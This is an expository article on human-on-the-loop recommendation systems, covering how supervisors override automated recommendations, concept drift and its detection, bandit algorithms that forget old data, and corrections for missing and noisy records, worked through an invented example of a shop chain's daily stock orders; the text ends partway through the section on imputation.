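# Human-on-the-loop recommendation systems: supervising and overriding automated recommendations when data change, are missing or are noisy

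## What "human on the loop" means and how such a system works

In a human-on-the-loop recommendation system, recommendations take effect by default while a person watches and can stop or change them. It falls between a system that advises a person, who then decides, and one that runs unsupervised. One person can supervise far more decisions this way than they could make themselves, but it is hard to find a few bad recommendations among many good ones, often using the same data that caused the errors.

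A recommendation is an action, ranking, price, order or classification that a system proposes for a particular case. Two kinds of system produce them. Consumer recommenders rank films, songs, products or videos for an individual, mostly using past behaviour such as clicks and ratings. Operational recommenders propose actions for an organisation, such as charging a certain price, sending a van by a certain route or treating a scan as abnormal. A bad film suggestion wastes a few minutes of the viewer's time, and only the viewer can say that it was bad. A bad stock order or diagnosis can do much more harm, but it can usually be checked against later facts.

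In an invented example, a chain of shops uses a system that proposes 10,000 stock orders at 16:00 each day, one for each product in each shop that may need restocking, and sends them to the suppliers at 18:00. Between those times, a manager at head office can change or cancel any order. If the manager is ill, busy or content with the list, the orders go out unchanged. The manager is the supervisor, meaning the person on the loop, whatever their job title. An override is any act by which a supervisor stops, replaces or changes a recommendation.

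### A gate or a switch

People use terms like "human in the loop" loosely. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, an approach that keeps "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and dismisses it as too vague to mean anything in practice. That definition would cover both the manager above and a worker who labels training data.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, which is to remove the person and check whether the process still produces a decision. If it doesn't, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the process runs by default but the person could have prevented or changed the result, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. If nobody can intervene, people are out of the loop. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, following earlier definitions by Methnani and colleagues,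 give collision detection as a case where an out-of-the-loop design is right, because people react too slowly to help.

The test sometimes classifies people differently than their job descriptions would. Suppose the chain required the manager to press "approve" before any order went out, and the manager did so every evening without reading the list. That manager would be in the loop, because no supplier would receive an order without the click. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become. Such a sign-off may not protect anyone if the manager doesn't read the orders. A manager who reads the list closely and changes nothing has made no causal difference to that evening's orders, though he or she would have challenged a bad one. A manager who changes an order becomes a necessary cause of that order but remains on the loop for the process as a whole.

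Kaya and Bogers studied a recommender at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. When a recruiter opens a vacancy, the system lists suitable candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter may use the list or skip it and search by hand. The system is in-the-loop because Jobindex contacts no candidate until a recruiter decides to. It would be on-the-loop if it wrote to the top twenty candidates at 18:00 unless a recruiter objected, even if the algorithm and screen stayed the same.

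The same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes but picks its own route around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Similarly, viewers of a video service are in the loop for what plays next if a film plays only when they select it, and on the loop if autoplay starts the next episode unless they stop it. In both cases the service ranks and displays items without any action by the viewer, so someone else would have to supervise the ranking, perhaps an editor at the service who can remove an item.

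### Before, during and after the decision

Supervisors can act at different times, and Baum and Laux separate three modes. In the synchronous mode the supervisor can intervene before a given recommendation takes effect. In the asynchronous mode the supervisor reviews what has already happened, say in a weekly audit, and changes how the system will behave from then on. In the anticipatory mode the supervisor sets limits in advance and revises them in the light of experience. (Limits that nobody can revisit are just part of the design, on their account.)

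The shop chain can use all three modes. The manager who cuts an order for 900 cartons of milk to 90 at 17:40 is supervising synchronously, the only mode that can correct an individual order the system has already got wrong. If she looks through last week's orders on Monday, finds that the system has been over-ordering bread and asks the developers to retrain it, she is supervising asynchronously, too late to change those orders. A standing rule that no order may exceed three times the product's recent average is anticipatory supervision.

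The evening check is synchronous despite its two-hour delay, because Baum and Laux's criterion is whether the supervisor can act before the output takes effect. They call periodic review of this kind "synchronous with latency". Their own example is slightly awkward, since its decisions go out only after a batch review, and a review that must happen before release looks like a gate by their own test. The chain's deadline avoids this problem because the orders go out at 18:00 whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

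*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader scheme that assigns these jobs to different people. It defines oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers watch aggregate behaviour and recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. The separation matters because the two kinds of supervisor see different problems. A manager with one evening's list can spot an absurd order, but a slow rise in error across all shops may be visible only in a chart of three months.

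### From undersea robots to a ten-level scale

The idea goes back to the 1970s, when engineers wanted machines to work on the seabed. Divers faced serious danger there, and a poor communication link made it hard to steer a machine's every movement by hand. The engineers turned to supervisory control, in which the operator gives a computer a short task, the computer carries it out through its own sensors and motors, and the operator watches and takes over when necessary. With one experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could program it to unscrew a nut, start the program with a button, and regain manual control by pulling on the control stick.

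Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, named it after how a human supervisor works with subordinate staff. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, quote his list of the supervisor's roles: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience. In terms of the three modes, planning and teaching are largely anticipatory, monitoring and intervening are synchronous, and learning is the purpose of asynchronous review. A manager who can only cancel recommendations has perhaps two of these five roles.

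Rakova and Chowdhury also found that this model fits consumer recommenders in two directions. The user can be the supervisor, who reads the list of items as a display and steers the system with clicks. But the recommended items also influence what the user wants next, so the recommender can equally be drawn as the user's supervisor. This is a reason for caution in treating a viewer's clicks as supervision. By contrast, earlier recommendations do not usually make a manager who overrides a milk order want less milk.

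Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a scale of automation that runs from full manual control to full autonomy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, described ten levels and applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore be high on the scale for one function and low for another. For choosing an action, the levels correspond to positions around the loop roughly as follows.

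| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Gives no help (1), lists all the options (2), narrows them to a few (3) or suggests one (4) | In the loop: nothing happens until the person acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop: approval is a gate |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop, in time to stop this action |
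| 7–9 | Acts first, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or only when the computer selects the case for notice (9) | On the loop for later actions, at most |
| 10 | Acts without regard to people | Out of the loop |

The shop chain is at level 6. Baum and Laux point out that the scale presents the step from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment of machine authority, although it changes the kind of causal role the person has. At level 5 the system orders only what the manager approves, so if the manager is inattentive, the shelves stay empty and somebody telephones. At level 6 the system places orders unless the manager vetoes them, so the same inattention sends 10,000 orders, nearly all of them fine, and there may be no sign that nobody was checking. This is one reason why automation complacency, which means checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant,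 is so hard to see from outside.

### One evening's orders, from data to retraining

The chain's system starts from records of till sales, deliveries, stock counts, prices, calendar dates and weather forecasts. During training, software fits a model to past records so that it predicts sales from the other quantities. At 16:00 the model forecasts tomorrow's demand for each product in each shop, and a separate rule turns the forecast into an order, allowing for the stock already on the shelf and how long the product keeps. Errors can enter at either step, so even a good forecast leads to a bad order if the shelf count is wrong.

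Three kinds of trouble with the records come up again and again.

Drift is a change, after a model is trained, in its inputs or in the relation between those inputs and the correct answers. If a large office next to one of the shops closes, that shop no longer sells as many sandwiches on the same weekday in the same weather.

Data are missing when the records lack a value that the system needs. This does most harm when the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself, which statisticians call data missing not at random. Tills record only sales, and sales stop when the shelf is empty, so the chain can't measure full demand on the days when demand is highest. Jobindex may have a similar gap. It trained its recommender on candidates' replies to recruiters, and Kaya and Bogers report that 71% of the roughly 1.35 million candidates contacted in their data never replied. If candidates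 who disliked a suggestion were less likely to reply, the replies overstate how much candidates liked the suggestions.

Noise is error in the data the system does have. If a customer buys three flavours of yoghurt and the cashier scans the strawberry one three times, strawberry looks more popular than it is and the other two look unsold. Ratings are noisy too. Rakova and Chowdhury cite several studies in which users rated the same item differently at different times. They also cite work by Said and colleagues on a "magic barrier", a level of accuracy beyond which a recommender can only fit the inconsistencies in its data.

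The manager now has 120 minutes for 10,000 orders, or 0.72 seconds each. She cannot read them all, so a rule has to select which orders she sees, and she can catch errors only in those. Count an order as right if the shop neither runs short nor has to throw goods away, and suppose the system's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are right, is 98%. Then 200 orders each evening are wrong, and a screen that shows her 300 orders at random will include about six of them.

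It also matters where the shop manager's own view of demand comes from. Baum and Laux distinguish supervisors who could form the same judgment without the system from those whose thinking the system has shaped. A warehouse operator who watches robots on camera and knows the building is the first kind. A clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system may have learned from it which patients to consider in danger, and may apply the same criteria even when overriding it. The second kind of supervisor can be very skilled and still miss what the system misses. For the shop manager, a phone call from a branch about the closed office is more useful than another chart of the forecast, because the call gives her information from outside the system.

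The orders go out at 18:00 with any overrides she has made. The tills record sales over the next few days, and these records are added to the data for the next round of training. The records do not show what would have sold under the orders she replaced. If she cut an order and the shop ran out, the till shows low sales, and a model trained only on till records may count the cut as correct.

### Two standards of success

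*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible standards for successful supervision. One is that the person and the system together do better than the system alone, and the other is that they do no worse than the person alone. Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the other.

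For yes-or-no decisions the arithmetic is simple. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record each case as three digits, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order: the person's own judgment, the system's, the final decision. So 101 is a case where the person was right, the system was wrong and the person prevailed. Assume that when person and system agree, the final decision follows them both. Then

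$$\Pr(\text{final right}) - \Pr(\text{system right}) = \Pr(101) - \Pr(010)$$

$$\Pr(\text{final right}) - \Pr(\text{person right}) = \Pr(011) - \Pr(100)$$

A person and system together are right more often than the system alone if good overrides outnumber bad ones. They do no worse than the person alone if the system's recommendations fix the person's errors at least as often as they cause new ones. Stock orders are quantities, so the person and system can be wrong in different ways, but the first comparison is still easy to make. Suppose the manager changes 150 of the 10,000 orders. She corrects 100 wrong orders, makes 30 right ones wrong, and replaces 20 wrong orders with other wrong ones. The number of right orders rises from 9,800 to 9,870. The second comparison is harder because nobody can write 10,000 orders by hand in an evening. The chain would have to ask managers to order a sample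 of products without seeing the system's figures.

Schlicker and colleagues' own experiment shows that the two standards can give different results. Forty-eight physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from a system that grew steadily worse. While the system was right 90% of the time, the assisted participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its recommendations. When its reliability fell to 60% and below, they beat the system but did worse than the unaided baseline, which came from the half of the group who gave a first answer before seeing the system's. The first standard, comparison with the system alone, suits ordinary days with a good system. When the system fails, beating it is easy, and the second standard, comparison with unaided people, is the one that shows whether its recommendations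 are making people's answers worse.

A person and a system working as a pair usually do better than the person alone but often do worse than the system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, pairs outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the system. Pairs outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the system, but fell 0.54 short of the system when the system was better. In one experiment covered in the paper, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the system with 73% and the pair with 69%. For bird photographs, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%.

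The pattern has held since the arrival of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. It found that combining people with AI gave a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or the system alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the system alone, so the loss is based on much less evidence than the gain.

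These results apply only partly to on-the-loop systems. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision, which is an in-the-loop design. When a supervisor on the loop does nothing, the system's accuracy stays the same. On-the-loop pairs would therefore probably score closer to the system alone than these experiments suggest, which is an advantage only until the system drifts.

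Both standards also count all cases equally, but supervision may be worthwhile because of only a few. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They list three ways it can succeed, from easiest to hardest: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and outperforming both the person and the system alone. A manager who makes thirty yoghurt orders wrong by a carton or two but stops one order for 90,000 cartons has lowered the system's accuracy, yet the chain would still be right to keep her.

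## Recommending when the world changes

The 98% reliability assumed for the shop chain holds only while customers, products and suppliers behave roughly as they did in the training records, and they rarely do so for long. Developers can give old data less weight, retrain the system, or run software that raises an alarm when something changes. All three require developers to guess how fast things are changing, and some also require prompt data on how earlier recommendations turned out.

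### What changes, and how fast

A model learns a relation, written p(y|x), between inputs x (weekday, weather, price) and right answers y (what the shop will sell). *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) separates real drift, a change in p(y|x), from virtual drift, a change only in the distribution of inputs, p(x). In its example, someone reads property news while looking for a flat. If the news site hires a new editor with a different style, the drift is virtual, because the articles change but those on flats are still the relevant ones. Once the reader has bought a home and starts planning a holiday, the drift is real, because the same kinds of article arrive but those on holidays are now relevant and those on flats no longer are.

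For the chain, a heatwave hotter than any in its records is virtual drift. The relation between heat and ice cream sales may be unchanged, but the model has no data on such days and can still order badly. The closure of the office next to one shop, by contrast, is real drift.

Inputs can change quickly. *SAGE-PAIR* (2026) analysed a log of short-video use in which only 48.8% of one day's users had also appeared the day before, although the mix of video categories hardly changed. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) tracked the daily mix of users and items in an industrial system and found that it kept moving away from the first day's mix without levelling off.

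People's preferences also change. For a consumer recommender this is real drift, because the user's taste determines the right recommendation. *WASP* (2026) found signs of this drift in product reviews and paper abstracts, where two texts by the same person were less alike the further apart in time they were written. A language model predicted a person's writing better when given that person's newest abstracts (a loss of 1.99, where lower is better) than when given their oldest (2.05), which helped hardly more than a stranger's (2.06). However, writing is only an indirect measure of what people want.

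In an operational system, the organisation's priorities can change too. Suppose head office decides that waste is now worse than an empty shelf. Customers buy as before and the forecasts are as accurate as ever, but the orders that used to be right are now too large. Retraining the forecasting model would not help, so somebody has to change the rule that turns forecasts into orders.

The speed of a change affects which remedy works. Gama and colleagues illustrate sudden drift with a factory sensor replaced by one that is calibrated differently, and incremental drift with a sensor that slowly wears out. They use "gradual drift" to mean that the old and new patterns alternate for a while, as when a reader keeps going back to an old interest. A single unusual day is an outlier, and adapting to it makes a system's recommendations worse.

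Seasonal changes are a borderline case of drift. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter that accompanies a software toolkit for data streams, lists them as recurring change. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) doesn't count them as drift because people expect them. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. A model can learn Christmas as part of the normal pattern if it has the date as an input and several years of records. For a model with only last autumn's records, December will be drift.

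### How much of the past to use

Suppose the chain wants to estimate p, the share of evenings on which a shop sells out of sandwiches. The simplest method that allows for change is a sliding window, which averages the last n evenings and ignores everything older. Exponential discounting has no cut-off. After each new observation $x_t$, the software updates its estimate $A$ by

$$A_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)A_{t-1}$$

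so an observation that is k steps old has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. With α = 0.1, the newest evening counts for 10% of the estimate and one ten evenings older for about 3.5%. Discounting needs only one stored number, while a window needs all n observations.

Either way, someone must choose how fast to forget. A short window gives a jumpy estimate based on few evenings, and a long window gives a steady estimate of how things used to be. If p moves by d with every observation, the variance of the average is about p(1−p)/n. The observations are about n/2 steps old on average, so the estimate also lags behind the truth by about dn/2. The expected squared error is therefore

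$$E(n) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \left(\frac{dn}{2}\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

For p = 0.5 and d = 0.001, that is about 79 observations. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for several windows.

| Window n | Error from chance | Error from lag | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 11.2 |
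| 40 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| 79 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 160 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 15.0 | 15.3 |

Using a window half or twice the best length does modest harm, so a rough guess at d is good enough. The best length also depends fairly weakly on the speed of drift. If p moves eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long.

The chain can do better by pooling shops. If p moves by 0.001 a day and ten similar shops each supply one observation a day, the drift per observation is only 0.0001. The best window is about 368 observations, or 37 days, and the typical error falls from 6.9 points to 3.2. This works only if the ten shops change together. If an office closes beside one of them, the pooled average will barely move.

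The calculation assumes slow, steady drift. After a sudden change, the best estimate uses only data from after the change, but a fixed window cannot adjust its length to do this. A 79-day window also contains no data from last December, so a system needs some older data to account for seasonal patterns.

### Systems that must try an option to learn about it

A sales forecasting system can learn from each day's sales regardless of what it predicted, but a system that picks which of eight snacks to display by the till learns only about the snack it displayed. Statisticians call the second case a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, a common family of solutions, score each option by its average past reward plus a bonus that is larger for options with less data, and pick the option with the highest score.

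Ordinary UCB tries a losing option less and less often. This is efficient if nothing changes, but the system may take a very long time to discover that the losing snack has become the favourite. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the currently best option. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proved that any method, not just UCB, whose regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes must have regret of at least order T/log T over T rounds with abrupt changes. This is close to a constant loss every round.

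The same paper analysed two versions that forget. Sliding-window UCB scores option i at round t as

$$\bar X_i(\tau) + B\sqrt{\frac{\xi \log \min(t,\tau)}{N_i(\tau)}}$$

where $\bar X_i(\tau)$ is the option's average reward within the last τ rounds, $N_i(\tau)$ is how often the system chose it in those rounds, and B and ξ are constants. As old trials leave the window, $N_i$ falls and the bonus grows until the system tries the option again. Discounted UCB does the same with fading weights.

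The length of memory is again the difficulty. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) sets the discount factor for K options at

$$\gamma = 1 - K^{-1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V_T}\right)^{-2/3}$$

where $V_T$ limits the total change in average rewards. The effective memory, 1/(1−γ), shrinks with the two-thirds power of the rate of change, exactly as the best window did above. But the designer has to supply $V_T$ in advance.

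Performance in practice seems to depend a lot on such choices. Chen (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, simulated sudden and gradual change using film ratings and a public bandit dataset. A well-configured sliding window performed well, but discounting failed, and its regret grew in proportion to time. The 2008 paper had proved both methods nearly optimal, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to discounting itself. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proved that no sliding window length achieves the best possible growth rate of regret, even when rewards change at most once.

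Forgetting old data also makes the supervisor's job harder. A bandit algorithm will sometimes recommend an option with a poor record to test whether it has improved. Unless the screen marks these recommendations as tests, a manager may reasonably mistake them for errors and cancel them.

### Recommenders that model time

Older consumer recommenders mostly treated taste as fixed. Matrix factorisation, for many years the standard method, predicts user u's rating of item i as

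$$\hat r_{u,i} = \mu + b_u + b_i + P_u \cdot Q_i$$

Here μ is the average rating, $b_u$ reflects how generously the user rates, $b_i$ reflects how much people like the item, and $P_u \cdot Q_i$ reflects how well the user's tastes match the item's traits. Yehuda Koren's time-aware version let user and item characteristics change over time.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Sparse online collaborative filtering with dynamic regularization*, instead updated these quantities after every rating. On 100,000 film ratings, their method's error stayed near 1.04 stars whether the model used 5 or 40 traits per user. A competing method's error ranged from 0.99 at its best setting to 1.49 at its worst. The new method was much less sensitive to the choice of setting, but the competing method was more accurate when well tuned.

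Newer systems treat a user's history as a sequence and predict the next event. HSTU, a 2024 model from Meta, uses the time between events as well as their order, so a song played this morning can affect the prediction differently from one played last year.

The model still becomes less accurate as its training data age. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a study at Spotify, used HSTU on listening records from about 10,000 users and some 10 million tracks and podcasts. The researchers trained it on data from 2015 up to 1 January 2022 and tested it on later listening without retraining. They measured accuracy with NDCG@10, which is higher when what the user actually played next is nearer the top of the model's ten-item list. With the initial score set to 1, it fell to 0.970 at one week, 0.919 at one month, 0.882 at one year and 0.691 at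 three years. New releases and changing tastes both contribute to this decline, but their effects cannot be separated using these figures.

The study also tested updates every six months. Adding a random 20% of the new data recovered 38% of the gap between no retraining and retraining on all of it after one year, and 42% after three. A more careful selection recovered 72% and 78%. It favoured listening histories that would change the model's parameters in a similar direction to the previous month's listening, and penalised near-duplicates. So a company that can't afford full retraining can still avoid most of the loss from not retraining, though selecting the data also takes computation.

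Many published test scores give little evidence of how a recommender's performance changes over time, because the tests mix past and future data. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 75 papers on sequential recommenders and found that 77.3% used leave-one-out testing, which hides each user's last action and trains on the rest. If one user's last action was in 2015, the training data can still include what other users did years later. A global time split avoids this by training only on events before a fixed date and testing on events after it.

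Gusak and colleagues compared how each test ranked several hundred model configurations across eight datasets. Leave-one-out rankings had an average correlation of 0.71 with those from the most realistic time-split test. The average was 0.91 for a time-split test that needs less computation because it predicts only one random later action per user. They also found that recent data can matter a lot. On a set of beauty-product reviews, adding back about two months of data held out for tuning raised NDCG@10 from 0.022 to 0.040, partly because the data were newer and partly because there were more of them.

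Sophisticated models don't always perform best on these harder tests. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026), a simple graph-based rule beat the learned models on five of six datasets under a global time split.

Simply removing old items sometimes helps. Google Discover, a personalised news and article feed, filters out items that newer ones have superseded or that have lost their relevance with age. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that this cut users' complaints about stale content by 54.9% over a two-year deployment.

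### Detecting a change

Retraining on a schedule takes no account of whether anything has changed. A drift detector is software that monitors a stream of numbers, often a model's errors, and raises an alarm when they shift by more than chance would explain. The Page-Hinkley test, which descends from factory quality control in the 1950s, is among the simplest. In the form that *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) uses, it keeps a running total

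$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + z_t - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold λ. For sandwiches at the shop whose neighbouring office closes, it would work as follows.

1. Each morning, the software subtracts yesterday's sales from the forecast. It then subtracts the usual average of this error and divides by its usual standard deviation, which gives z.
2. It adds z to the running total and takes off a small allowance δ, so that ordinary variation does not accumulate.
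3. If the total is below zero, it resets the total to zero.
4. If the total passes λ, it alerts the manager.

With δ = 0.5 and λ = 5, the numbers might be:

| Day | z | Running total g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two days before the closure | 0.2 | 0 |
| One day before | −0.4 | 0 |
| First day after | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Second | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Third | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Fifth | 1.9 | 5.5 (alarm) |

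None of these days would be unusual alone, but five in the same direction are. A single day with z = 4 would raise the total to 3.5, and the total would then fall by about 0.5 a day. A lower λ gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Correlated data also cause false alarms, as might happen with shop sales during a rainy week. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* got about ten times too many alarms from the test on radio-network data until it averaged the observations in blocks of 100.

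ADWIN and DDM also appear in most comparisons. ADWIN keeps a window of recent data, compares its older and newer parts, and drops the older part when their averages differ too much. DDM warns when a model's error rate is about two standard deviations above its best level and declares drift at three. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), ADWIN detected the most real changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but responded more slowly.

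It's unclear whether drift detectors beat a simple retraining schedule. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) tested them on short streams of cloud-computing workloads with four kinds of drift. ADWIN and DDM never raised an alarm, and Page-Hinkley raised one in each. Updating the model every five steps, regardless of drift, did about as well as using the paper's own detector.

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing four models on 11 data streams that included electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. Two were random forests (standard classifiers built from many decision trees) retrained at fixed intervals, one on all past data and the other on only the latest batch. The other two were online forests, one of which had built-in drift detection. When all four could update only at the same fixed intervals, the forest retrained on all past data was the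 most accurate on eight streams, and the one retrained on the latest batch was the most accurate on the other three. Old data evidently remain useful more often than the window calculation might suggest, because that calculation tracks a single average, whereas a model with many inputs can learn which old records resemble current ones.

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift detection is ill-posed. Outside simulations, nobody knows when drift happened, so nobody can check the alarms. Better accuracy after an alarm and retraining doesn't prove the alarm was right, because retraining on fresh data often helps anyway. This seems a strong argument against using detectors merely to time retraining, but it is weaker for a system with a supervisor, where an alarm can also prompt someone to look at tonight's orders before 18:00. The experiments did not test that use, because they measured the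 accuracy of classifiers working alone.

### When outcomes arrive late

Detectors that monitor errors depend on knowing which recommendations were wrong. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) notes that these detectors assume the right answer for each prediction arrives before the next prediction. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) points out that production systems rarely satisfy this assumption. The chain knows by the next morning how many sandwiches it sold, but it may take a month to learn that it ordered too much of a cheese with a 30-day shelf life.

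*DT-GOL* (2026) calls the time between a change and the arrival of the first outcomes from after it the "blind adaptation zone". If demand for the cheese drops on 1 March, the waste figures that arrive during March are for orders placed in February. The error rate looks normal, so the detector raises no alarm, and retraining on those figures fits the model more closely to a relation that no longer holds. If the detector then needs five days of bad results, the alarm comes 35 days after the change. At 100 bad orders an evening, the chain will have sent 3,500 by then. A change that lasts only three weeks is over before the alarm, and retraining at that point may do more harm than good.

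One remedy is to monitor the inputs, which are available immediately. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, developed a label-free method of this kind at American Express, where true outcomes are not instantly available. But Gower-Winter and colleagues explain that monitoring inputs alone cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and right answers. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, add that input monitors tend to give more false alarms, since inputs can change in ways that do not affect the recommendations.

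A second option is to use a proxy, an early measure that usually tracks the final outcome. For cheese, the chain could use first-week sales to estimate waste. This helps only while first-week sales keep their usual relation to waste, and that relation can drift as well.

### What drift looks like from the supervisor's chair

Suppose several large employers start letting their staff work from home on Fridays. The system still recommends the usual amount of lunch food for shops near offices, so 400 orders that would once have been right are now too large. With the usual 200 errors, that makes 600 wrong orders out of 10,000, and reliability falls from 98% to 94%. Each of the 400 orders looks normal because it closely resembles last Friday's.

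The system's stated confidence doesn't help, because a model that nobody has retrained computes its confidence from the same inputs as its forecast. If it used to give a range of 35 to 45 sandwiches for a dry Friday in May, it still gives that range now, even if the shop will sell 15. When the inputs themselves change, the confidence may change too, but not necessarily by the right amount.

Drift also makes errors add up. If 100 sandwich orders are each wrong by about six in random directions, the errors largely cancel and the chain's total is off by around 60. If all 100 are six too high, the chain throws away 600 sandwiches. A random sample of 300 orders from that Friday would contain about 18 wrong ones instead of the usual six, with nothing to show that they were related. If the orders were sorted by product and type of location, the 400 bad ones would appear together, and a call from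 one shop about its empty lunch counter could lead the manager to check them all.

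## Recommending from incomplete and noisy records

Even if customers never changed their habits, some of the chain's orders would still be wrong because its records are incomplete and partly inaccurate. Collecting more of the same records often doesn't help. If the tills don't record unmet demand, a thousand days of sales underestimate demand as badly as ten days do. To correct such errors, developers need to know what caused them, which they usually can't learn from the records alone.

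### Why values go missing

Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds. Data are missing completely at random when the chance of recording a value does not depend on any quantity of interest. If a faulty disk erases a few random days of a chain's sales records, the chain has fewer days to learn from, but the remaining days are still typical.

Data are confusingly called "missing at random" when the chance that a record is missing depends only on things the system has recorded. Suppose a chain's small shops have old tills that lose a fifth of their records. A plain average of the surviving records then gives large shops too much weight, but the chain can average small and large shops separately and combine the two figures in the right proportions.

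Data missing not at random, such as demand on days when a shelf empties, are harder to handle, because grouping similar records doesn't correct the average. Suppose customers want 10 sandwiches on half of all days and 20 on the other half, and the shop stocks 12. The till records 10 sales on slow days and 12 on busy ones, so recorded sales average 11, while demand averages 15.

Dropping the days when the shelf emptied makes the estimate worse, because only slow days remain and their average is 10. Basing new orders on average recorded sales is also harmful. If the shop stocks 11, recorded sales average 10.5. If it then stocks 10.5 on average, recorded sales fall to 10.25, and orders keep falling towards 10 even though demand hasn't changed.

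Statisticians call such records censored because on a busy day the chain knows only that demand was at least 12. The time of the last sale can help estimate the actual demand. If customers arrive steadily over a ten-hour day and the last sandwich sells after six hours, demand was about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. Alternatively, the chain could stock 25 on a few randomly chosen days and accept some waste in return for complete records.

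Ratings have similar gaps. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, point out that people mostly watch and rate films they like, and that an advertising system mostly shows ads it predicts will interest someone. So both users' choices and the system's recommendations leave gaps in the data.

Suppose 100 people have seen a film. Fifty would give it a 5, and each of them submits a rating with probability 0.8. The other fifty would give it a 1, and each submits a rating with probability 0.2. On average the service receives 40 fives and 10 ones, with a mean of 4.2, although the mean opinion of all 100 people is 3.0. The service can't detect this error from the ratings alone, because a different audience could produce the same ratings. If 80 people would give a 5 and 20 would give a 1, and each submitted a rating with probability 0.5, the service would also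 receive 40 fives and 10 ones on average, but the mean opinion would be 4.2.

### Imputation, propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation

There are three standard corrections. Let $y_j$ be the value of interest for case j, such as a rating or the error in a predicted rating, and let $o_j$ be 1 if the system recorded it and 0 if not. Let $\hat y_j$ be a model's guess at the value, and $\hat p_j$ an estimate of the chance of recording it, called the propensity. With N cases in total, the three estimates of the mean are:

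$$\text{Imputation:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \left[o_j y_j + (1-o_j)\hat y_j\right]$$

$$\text{Inverse propensity weighting:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \frac{o_j y_j}{\hat p_j}$$

$$\text{Doubly robust estimation:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \left[\hat y_j + \frac{o_j\,(y_j-\hat y_j)}{\hat p_j}\right]$$

Imputation replaces each missing rating with an estimate. The 50 viewers who did not rate the film would have given it 10 fives and 40 ones, a mean of 1.8, and using 1.8 for each of them gives the correct overall mean of 3.0. But a model trained only on the ratings received would probably predict about 4.2 for these viewers too, leaving the estimated overall mean at about 4.2.

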